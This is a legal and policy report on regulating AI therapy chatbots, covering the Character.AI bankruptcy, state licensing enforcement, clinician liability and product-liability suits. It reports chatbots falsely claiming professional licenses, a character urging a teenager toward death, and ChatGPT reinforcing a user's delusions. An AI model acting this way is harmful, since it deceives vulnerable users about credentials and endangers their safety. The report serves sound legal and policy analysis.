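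A dispute over General Motors suggests how much liability for a seller's conduct a buyer can escape. In 2009, a bankruptcy court approved the sale of the old company's business to a new one, also free and clear. Texas sued the new company in 2024 over its collection of drivers' data. The company returned to the bankruptcy court and argued that the sale order barred Texas from using the old company's conduct to seek damages, according to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. The court ordered Texas to strike allegations from its suit, according to JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*.

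If the Delaware court approves similar terms, the buyer of Character.AI would have a good defense against penalties for what Emilie told people in April 2026, but no defense for what a character tells someone in 2027. Pennsylvania wants only to change future conduct, so it would lose less than a state that wants money.

After failing to agree on terms with Character.AI before it filed for bankruptcy, a large group of state attorneys general filed a notice with the court on October 14 (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and they wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, check ages using more than a self-declared birthdate, and add crisis safeguards. The standard sale contract that the company then offered to bidders contained none of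 the states' nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale on November 24. They argued in a filing that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company has since announced that accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer, which meets part of one demand. Its announcement contains no promise about therapist characters.

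Hong found that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was created on November 13, a day before Character Technologies chose it as the opening bidder, and that the company asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential. A licensing board therefore could not learn from the public filings who would be answerable for a future chatbot like Emilie.

### Enforcement under the new AI laws

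Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI therapy, but the first suit came from a state without one. There seems to be no public record of a fine, a hearing or a named investigation under either law, after 16 months in Illinois and 17 in Nevada. Licensing agencies generally keep complaints confidential until they bring charges, so undisclosed investigations may be under way.

| State | Legal basis | Action on public record by early December 2026 |
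|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Medical Practice Act | Suit against Character Technologies, May 2026; no reported ruling |
| Kentucky | Attorney general's enforcement powers | Suit against Character Technologies and its founders, January 2026 |
| Texas | Attorney general's enforcement powers | Investigation of Character.AI; no reported outcome |
| Illinois | AI therapy ban | None found |
| Nevada | AI therapy ban | None found |
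| Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | 2026 AI therapy laws | None found after four to six months |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbot law | None found |

Illinois's act has still changed what some companies do. Slingshot AI withdrew its Ash app from the state, and the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who tried to download it there saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, changed its website's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Other companies told the AP that they would change nothing until the law was clearer.

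Slingshot followed a strict reading of the act before anyone enforced it, and Illinois residents lost a product that its developer had at least studied. Earkick kept its users by changing its wording. When regulators don't visibly enforce a law, it is hardest on the companies that take it most seriously, and their users may move to companies that don't.

### The obstacles for a licensing board

Boards mostly learn about misconduct from complaints, and users file few. To make up for this, the Consumer Federation of America and other advocacy groups filed a complaint in June 2025 about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They sent it to the mental-health licensing boards and attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). No mental-health board seems to have brought a public case against either company since.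 A licensing case came 11 months after the complaint, but it was on behalf of a medical board.

In February 2026, Pennsylvania set up a form, a hotline and an email address for reports about chatbots. It also created a 12-member task force to decide whether the chatbots, or license holders who use them, are breaking existing law. Having an investigator talk to a chatbot costs almost nothing, as Spotlight PA's reporter showed, so most boards could afford to start doing it now.

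Regulators could not enforce the rules one character at a time. If each of the 12 task force members checked 100 characters every working day, reviewing the 18 million on Character.AI would take about 60 years, and users would add more in the meantime. Only an order against the platform could work. The company would then have to stop any character from claiming a license, probably with a filter, and the state would have to test the filter from time to time.

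A board's funding matters most when it has to litigate. Where license fees fund the board, counselors and psychologists would pay for a long case against a technology company, and the case would take lawyers away from complaints about human therapists. Pennsylvania's department has its own prosecutors, who serve several boards. No state seems to have published what it spends on AI enforcement, so it is hard to tell how many states could do the same.

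Fines would not cover the cost of enforcement or do much to deter the company. Character.AI's premium plan costs $9.99 a month, so one month's fees from about 500 subscribers would cover California's maximum citation of $5,000. Court orders are more useful because a company that ignores one risks penalties for contempt.

Distance is a fairly small obstacle when the company is American. Pennsylvania served legal papers on Character Technologies in both California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Foreign companies are harder to reach. Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and a Pennsylvania judge has little power over a business with no staff or assets in the United States. The state's best hope would be to persuade Apple and Google to drop the app from their stores.

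User-made characters give companies an additional defense. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, and Character Technologies could argue that a user invented Emilie. This defense is fairly strong for the character's name and description but weak for the conversation, because the company's own model generated the license number in reply to a question. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects text that a model generates, but a state has a better chance if it bases its case on the model's replies rather than on the character's existence.

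The most difficult obstacle is proving that a company offers therapy at all, which Illinois's ban requires. Emilie's title made Pennsylvania's job easy. If Earkick's self-care chatbot still had exactly the conversations it had as an AI counselor, an Illinois investigator would need to show that the new description is a pretense, perhaps from old advertisements, internal messages or the search terms the company buys. The Associated Press reported that Earkick had adopted therapy terms partly because users wrote them in their reviews and the company wanted the app to appear in searches. Such evidence would help the state, but a board usually sees only the website unless a court orders the company to hand over its records.

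Under Utah's reasonable-person test, an investigator could rely on customers' reviews even after the company rewrote its description.

### Attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general avoid some of these difficulties. Consumer-protection laws forbid deception by any business, so attorneys general do not have to show that software practiced a profession. They can usually demand documents before suing and can pool staff across states, as they have in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

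Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026, four months before Pennsylvania's licensing agency sued. Naming the founders may help, because selling a company's assets does not normally release individuals from claims against them. Texas has investigated Character.AI for hosting chatbots that pose as mental-health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. The Texas attorney general announced the investigation in August 2025, and it also covered Meta's AI Studio, the other product in the advocacy groups' complaint. No result is public. Texas is not among the states that opposed the sale of Character.AI, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Illinois, Nevada and Utah all opposed it, though their AI therapy laws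 are quite different.

Attorneys general can show that a company lied about a license, but judging whether a chatbot handled a depressed user competently takes a clinician, and their offices have few. Licensing boards have clinicians but few lawyers. Pennsylvania's licensing agency coordinates with the attorney general's office, which is a sensible way to address both shortages.

Consumer-protection offices such as Utah's division have a narrower job. An inspector without clinical training can check whether a chatbot displayed a notice or its operator sold users' messages. Rules on disclosure and data sales are easier to enforce than a ban on therapy, but they achieve less.

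The FTC can act nationwide, so a company can't avoid it by leaving one state. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information on how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children. It does not seem to have brought a case against a company over a chatbot that posed as a therapist.

The FTC has a close precedent in its 2024 case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning would apply to an app that claims to be as good as a therapist, and the FTC would not need to decide who may practice therapy. The sum was small, partly because the FTC generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first deceptive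 practice. The commission also sets its priorities nationally, and a state that disagrees with them cannot make it act.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could block much of this enforcement by overriding state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems change truthful answers. Advocates who want the FTC to act against therapy chatbots are therefore turning to an agency that the president has also asked to help override some state AI rules.

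An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not seem to have passed a law that does. There also seems to be no federal suit against a state's AI therapy law. In late November, the attorneys general were still relying on state companion-chatbot laws in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

None of the federal proposals clearly exempts professional licensing, but ordinary practice acts would have a good chance of surviving them. The House's 2025 text exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI the same as comparable systems. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress leave states free to enforce general laws, such as fraud laws, against AI companies. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act covers anyone who falsely claims to be a doctor, so the state's suit would probably fall within both exceptions.

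Laws written for AI are more vulnerable to the March recommendations, which would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for things that are lawful without it. Illinois could defend its ban on selling AI therapy under that test because an unlicensed person may not sell therapy there either. Nevada's ban fits the test almost exactly because it applies to work that would be professional care if a person did it. Illinois's limits on clinicians would be harder to defend because the act forbids licensed therapists to let AI judge a client's mood, which they may lawfully do themselves.

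The recommendations would also keep states from penalizing AI developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. If Congress adopted that rule, a company that supplies a model to a therapy app would have a strong defense. A platform like Character.AI would argue that the users who create its psychiatrist characters are also third parties. Pennsylvania could still reply that the false license number came from Character.AI's own system.

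## Who answers for harm: supervising clinicians, companies and insurers

Pennsylvania's suit could stop Character.AI's characters from claiming to be licensed, but anyone they misled would have to sue for compensation themselves. Courts have established rules for such suits against human therapists but are only starting to work them out for software.

### The rules for human therapists

A client who sues a therapist for malpractice has to prove four things: that the therapist owed them a duty of care, that the therapist fell below the standard of care, that this failure caused an injury, and that a court can award money for that injury. The duty usually begins when the therapist takes the client on, and showing that the therapist fell below the standard normally takes another professional's testimony. Causation is often the hardest to prove because clients arrive already unwell, and the defense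 can argue that they would have got worse anyway.

A complaint to a licensing board is easier to make than a malpractice claim. The client needs no lawyer and does not have to prove an injury, and the board pays for the investigation. Boards can discipline therapists but generally cannot order them to pay damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence before a board may revoke a professional license, while a malpractice jury only has to find the client's account more likely than not. A therapist can therefore lose a lawsuit and keep the license on the same facts.

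Therapists can also owe a duty to people they have never met. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Warning the victim or calling the police may be enough.

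California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases in which a patient communicates to the therapist a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Other states have different rules, and in 1999 the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt any duty to warn.

All these rules carried over to distance counseling without much trouble. In *White v. Harris* (2011), the parents of a teenager who had died sued a psychiatrist who had seen her once, by video, as part of a research study. The Vermont Supreme Court held that this single consultation was enough to create a duty of care. Clients can also complain to their own state's board about a therapist in another state.

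The *Tarasoff* duty to protect people whom a client threatens was harder to carry over to remote therapy, because it varies by state and the therapist may not know where the client is. A therapist in Dallas whose client makes a threat from a hotel in San Diego may have to follow California's rule, and needs the phone number of the San Diego police, not the Dallas police.

### The clinician who uses AI

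Professional bodies have mostly told clinicians that they stay responsible for anything AI does on their behalf. The Federation of State Medical Boards took the firmest position, stating in its 2024 guidance that physicians who use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and that failing to apply human judgment to its output violates their professional duties. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology is more advisory. It asks psychologists to tell clients about the tools they use, check output for errors and bias, look into how vendors handle data, and make clinical decisions themselves.

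Neither document is legally binding, but both can matter in court. An expert witness explaining what a reasonable psychologist would have done in 2026 will probably cite the association's guidance. A therapist who pasted an AI-written risk assessment into a client's file without reading it would have little defense against that testimony.

Colorado has made the advice a legal duty by requiring therapists to take responsibility for reviewing what their AI tools produce. Read literally, the duty covers every AI-written appointment reminder, though boards are unlikely to insist that therapists review those. It clearly covers therapy notes, where an error about a client's drinking or suicidal thoughts could mislead the next clinician.

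The same act protects therapists less than it appears to when the software is at fault. Under one clause, nothing "in this section" makes a therapist liable for defects or failures attributable to the system's developer or deployer. But the clause is in the section on consumer protection, which deals mainly with misleading claims about AI, and it doesn't mention malpractice. A client whose therapist relied on a defective tool can still argue that a careful therapist would have noticed the defect, and a board can still discipline the therapist for failing to review the output. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary is broader, describing the whole act as imposing no liability on therapists for such defects. Even on that reading, the act would only avoid creating new liability and would leave existing malpractice liability in place.

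Another problem is that the section does not define "deployer." A therapist who sets up a chatbot for clients has arguably deployed it, so a solo practitioner could be on both sides of the clause.

Developers may also try to use it. The next sentence leaves their liability for defects to "applicable consumer protection law", which a developer could argue rules out a product-liability suit. A court would probably want clearer wording before taking away an injured client's ordinary right to sue, but the legislature could have avoided the argument by mentioning product liability.

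### Does review catch the mistakes?

All of this guidance depends on clinicians noticing when the AI output they review is wrong. No published study seems to have measured how often therapists catch dangerous replies from a therapy chatbot, so the evidence has to come from related research.

The closest experiment concerns doctors answering patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. For each of the four, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. The physicians were practicing doctors working in their own field, had few messages to review, and presumably knew they were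 being observed.

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not make their choices more accurate overall, and wrong recommendations made them less accurate. Experience helps somewhat in resisting wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The most experienced readers were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 percent and 20 percent for the least experienced.

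These studies probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the AI was wrong fairly often. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A good chatbot would make dangerous mistakes in far fewer than one reply in a hundred, so a therapist might approve a thousand acceptable replies before a bad one came up.

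Review also takes time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at UC San Diego who received AI drafts spent about 22 percent longer reading messages and no less time replying. But Koko, a peer-support service, reported in 2023 that response times halved to well under a minute when its volunteers supervised replies written by GPT-3, and that recipients rated these replies higher than ones humans wrote alone. Koko did not report how many bad replies the volunteers let through, and response time alone doesn't show whether a fast reviewer is efficient or has stopped reading.

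Review can still help. Therabot's supervisors found inappropriate replies and contacted the participants. But the study's count could include only the mistakes that staff found.

### Three ways to supervise 200 clients

Suppose one therapist supervises a chatbot that sends 20 replies a day to each of 200 clients, or 4,000 in total. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, the chatbot sends four dangerous replies a day. Suppose also that the therapist has six hours a day to review replies and spots a third of the dangerous ones they review, which is about the best detection rate for any of the errors in the Biro experiment.

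If the therapist must approve each reply before the client sees it, and needs 30 seconds to read the exchange and decide, the work takes more than 33 hours a day. Doing it in six hours would leave about five seconds per reply. At 30 seconds per reply, a therapist could serve 36 clients in six hours.

Live participation, which Colorado requires, takes even more of the therapist's time. If each client's 20 exchanges take 20 minutes, joining every client's exchanges would take almost 67 hours a day, and the therapist could realistically serve 18 clients.

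The therapist could instead read a sample of replies afterwards. Reading a random 5 percent would take less than two hours. Or software could flag the worrying ones. If it flagged 100 replies a day, including three of the four dangerous ones, and the therapist spent two minutes on each, the review would take more than three hours a day and miss the fourth dangerous reply.

| Arrangement | Therapist's time per day | Dangerous replies caught, out of four a day | When the therapist can act |
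|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each reply | 33 hours | 1.3 | Before the client sees it |
| Live participation | 67 hours | Unknown, probably more | Within moments |
| Random 5 percent sample | 1.7 hours | One every 15 days | Hours or days later |
| 100 flagged replies | 3.3 hours | 1 | Soon afterwards, if the therapist is on duty |

The result depends on the assumptions, including how safe the chatbot is. If one reply in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be one every 25 days, and few legislatures would pay for 33 hours of daily review to catch a third of them. Approval and live participation would still be impractical at this scale, because they take the same amount of time however safe the chatbot is. Flagging does nearly as well as full approval in a tenth of the time, as long as the flagging software works. The tests described earlier suggest that the software is weakest when danger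 builds up slowly and the user never states it.

Random sampling does little to protect an individual client. It is more useful for estimating how often the system fails, but the estimate leaves out any failures the reviewer misses. In a month the therapist would read 6,000 replies, about six of them dangerous, and would notice two of those. A board that relied on the therapist's report would put the failure rate at about a third of its true level.

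Sampling also makes it unclear whether a therapist has a duty under *Tarasoff* when a client tells the chatbot about a plan to hurt a former partner and the message isn't in the sample. California's statute covers threats that the patient communicates to the psychotherapist. The therapist could argue that the client told only a machine, while the former partner's family could argue that the therapist chose the machine, held the transcript and decided not to read it. No court seems to have ruled on this, and a therapist would be unwise to count on winning.

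Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A therapist who approves 4,000 replies a day is in that position. It would be fairer to hold the therapist responsible for decisions a person can make, such as which clients should use the chatbot and how quickly to respond to an alert, and to hold the company responsible for the quality of the replies. Malpractice law could probably reach that result through the standard of care, since no reasonable professional could read every reply. But guidance that makes clinicians responsible for all output works against that.

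### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Most people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist to sue, so their families have turned to product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. The first important test was a Florida lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. According to the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which took her allegations as true at that stage, he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that presented itself as a "licensed CBT therapist". His parents took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media for his problems. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character had urged him to come home to her.

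His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. All of them argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead.

On speech, the judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information, which seemed the most promising argument for companies challenging a ban on AI therapy. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and the judge was "not prepared" to hold that it was. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as expression. The ruling left it free to make a better argument later.

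Lawyers describe the ruling on products differently. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says it found that the app is a product if the defect is in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions it contains. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open. Both descriptions are defensible because the judge applied product law, but only to decide whether the case could continue, and the decision does not bind other courts.

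The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a car. Almost anyone would agree that an app has a design problem if it lacks age checks or has characters that insist they are real people. If a therapy chatbot tells a client with anorexia to skip lunch, the harm comes from what it said, and the company would call that expression. Garcia's lawyers would presumably answer that the company's training choices produced the sentence. Many possible claims fall near this line, since most bad therapy consists of saying the wrong thing.

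The judge also kept Google in the case, on two theories. The first treated Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. The second was that Google had knowingly given the company substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about people reading too much into chatbot text, and that Google had supplied computing services suited to the company's particular needs. A firm that only sells a therapy app standard access to its model would have a better defense, because routine business services don't count as substantial help.

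Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. The settlement gave the families a certain outcome but did not resolve the legal questions beyond the judge's earlier rulings.

### *Raine* and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Two of their allegations are particularly important legally. The first is that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but nothing stopped the conversations. The second is that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations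 about self-harm. If proven, the second would be strong evidence that a safer design was available, which helps a plaintiff who claims a design defect.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The second argument may weaken its defense as well as support it, because a human counselor who had found reason to refer a 16-year-old to a crisis line that many times would be expected to do more than repeat the advice.

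The case has moved slowly, and no trial seems to have started. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, grouped it with 11 others so that one court could manage them together, and halted them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines opposed it, probably because they had sued first and had little to gain from waiting for the other cases. By August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

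On October 14, 2026, four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and their lawyers expect the cases to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that the product was safe. Florida had sued in June. None of these state cases depends on whether ChatGPT was practicing a profession.

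The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepted that argument, it could matter as much for therapy as for medicine. In many states, breach of a safety statute is evidence of negligence, so a family could rely on a practice act in a negligence suit even if the licensing board had never enforced it against a company.

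### How product liability differs from malpractice

Unlike malpractice, which concerns a person's conduct toward a particular client, strict product liability concerns the condition of the product, so a careful manufacturer can still lose if the design was defective. A family suing an AI company on this basis doesn't have to prove a professional relationship, which avoids the problem that made Colorado's definition of psychotherapy so hard to apply to software.

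That advantage matters because people who counsel without a license sometimes have few legal duties to those they counsel. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled against the parents of a young man who had died by suicide after counseling from his pastors, holding that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. An AI company facing a negligence claim can argue that it owes no more than the pastors did. A plaintiff can reply that the pastors did not design and sell their conversations to hundreds of millions of people or have a system that counted danger signs. The company's argument is weaker against a claim that its product was defective.

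Product liability also helps third parties. In 1969, seven years before it decided *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court let bystanders sue the maker of a defective car, even if they were not identifiable in advance. One of the grouped cases is on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had told him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. A parallel suit involving Soelberg's own estate alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI had failed to stop that suit. A therapist in California would owe Adams protection only if her son had made a serious threat against her. Under product law, her estate can argue that a chatbot that reinforces delusions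 endangers people nearby.

The damages can differ too. For 2026, California caps noneconomic damages against health care providers, such as those for pain, at $470,000, or $650,000 if the patient died. The cap doesn't apply to an ordinary product claim against a software company, so a client hurt by a chatbot that a therapist supervised would have a financial reason to pursue the company.

The two kinds of case are difficult in much the same ways. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants, such as psychiatrists, who had taken charge of the patient. Families have to persuade a jury that the chatbot was a substantial cause, even though the person was often already in danger. Juries may be receptive. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued social media companies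 over addictive design, though an addictive feed is easier to compare across users than a private conversation is.

### What the insurers cover

A therapist's malpractice policy generally covers claims arising from the therapist's professional services. If a therapist approves a bad treatment plan that AI drafted, the policy should cover a resulting claim, because the mistake was in the therapist's professional judgment. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, and there seems to be no public count of how many now mention it.

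Coverage is less certain when a chatbot talks to clients between sessions. The insurer could argue that the software provided the service and that the policy doesn't insure software. Many policies also exclude illegal acts or work outside the license. An Illinois therapist who lets AI hold therapeutic conversations is breaking state law, so the insurer might refuse to pay a claim over a client's death. A therapist who wants to use such a system should first get the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers it.

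Business insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to nearly any use of AI. These exclusions aren't designed for therapists' malpractice policies, but a group practice usually buys several kinds of insurance and could lose part of its coverage at renewal without noticing.

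Insurers could in principle do some of a regulator's work by charging less to cover chatbots with good monitoring. But they need past claims to set prices, and there are hardly any for AI therapy. Without them, an insurer can guess at a price, charge a lot or refuse coverage, and the new exclusions suggest that many prefer to refuse.

Contracts between clinics and vendors also decide some of who pays for harm. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) warns of disputes between AI vendors and their business customers over indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A hospital system can bargain for that promise, but a solo therapist who accepts a vendor's standard terms online is unlikely to get it.

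| What the client was using | Who would probably answer | Insurance that might pay |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist working from an AI-drafted plan | The therapist | The malpractice policy, unless it excludes AI |
| A clinic's chatbot with a therapist supervising | The therapist, the clinic and the developer | Several policies, whose insurers may each blame the others |
| A therapy chatbot bought directly | The developer, perhaps the supplier of the model | The developer's policy, if it has one |
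| ChatGPT or another general-purpose chatbot | The company | The company's policies and its own funds |
| A companion chatbot whose maker is bankrupt | Perhaps the founders or a supplier | Any policy still in force |

### When nobody is left to pay

In the last row of the table, the injured person may have a good claim but no one to collect from. No clinician was involved, so there is no malpractice policy and no license for a board to revoke. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, is an example. It filed for bankruptcy after several families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

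Bankruptcy is harder on families than on regulators, because private lawsuits for money have to stop. A family can still prove its claim, usually before a district judge. It then shares what remains with the other unsecured creditors after secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers are paid. The company told the court it had more than 200 parties to notify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If the unsecured claims came to ten times the money left from the sale, a family with a $5 million judgment would get $500,000.

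Insurance may not cover harm discovered late, because many liability policies for technology companies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If parents find their child's chat transcripts a year after the company stopped paying premiums, their claim may come too late unless the company bought an extension.

The terms of the sale would probably protect the buyer, so plaintiffs would have to recover from the other defendants. Google had the money to settle with Garcia, and the judge's ruling had given her a way to pursue it. But the allegations against Google concerned its dealings with the company in 2023 and 2024, and a family whose child was hurt in 2026 might not be able to make the same claims. A small therapy start-up that rents a standard model may have no wealthy partner to sue.

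H.R. 7985, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would let people sue companies over chatbots that imply they hold a professional license, according to Alston & Bird. It would do little for someone whose chatbot claimed no license, or whose defendant had no money. Neither the state bans on AI therapy nor Utah's chatbot law appears to require companies to carry insurance. A few states, such as Indiana, run funds that add to malpractice awards, but only for claims against participating health care providers. At present, when an insolvent company's chatbot injures a user, the user's family and whoever pays for the user's medical care bear the cost.
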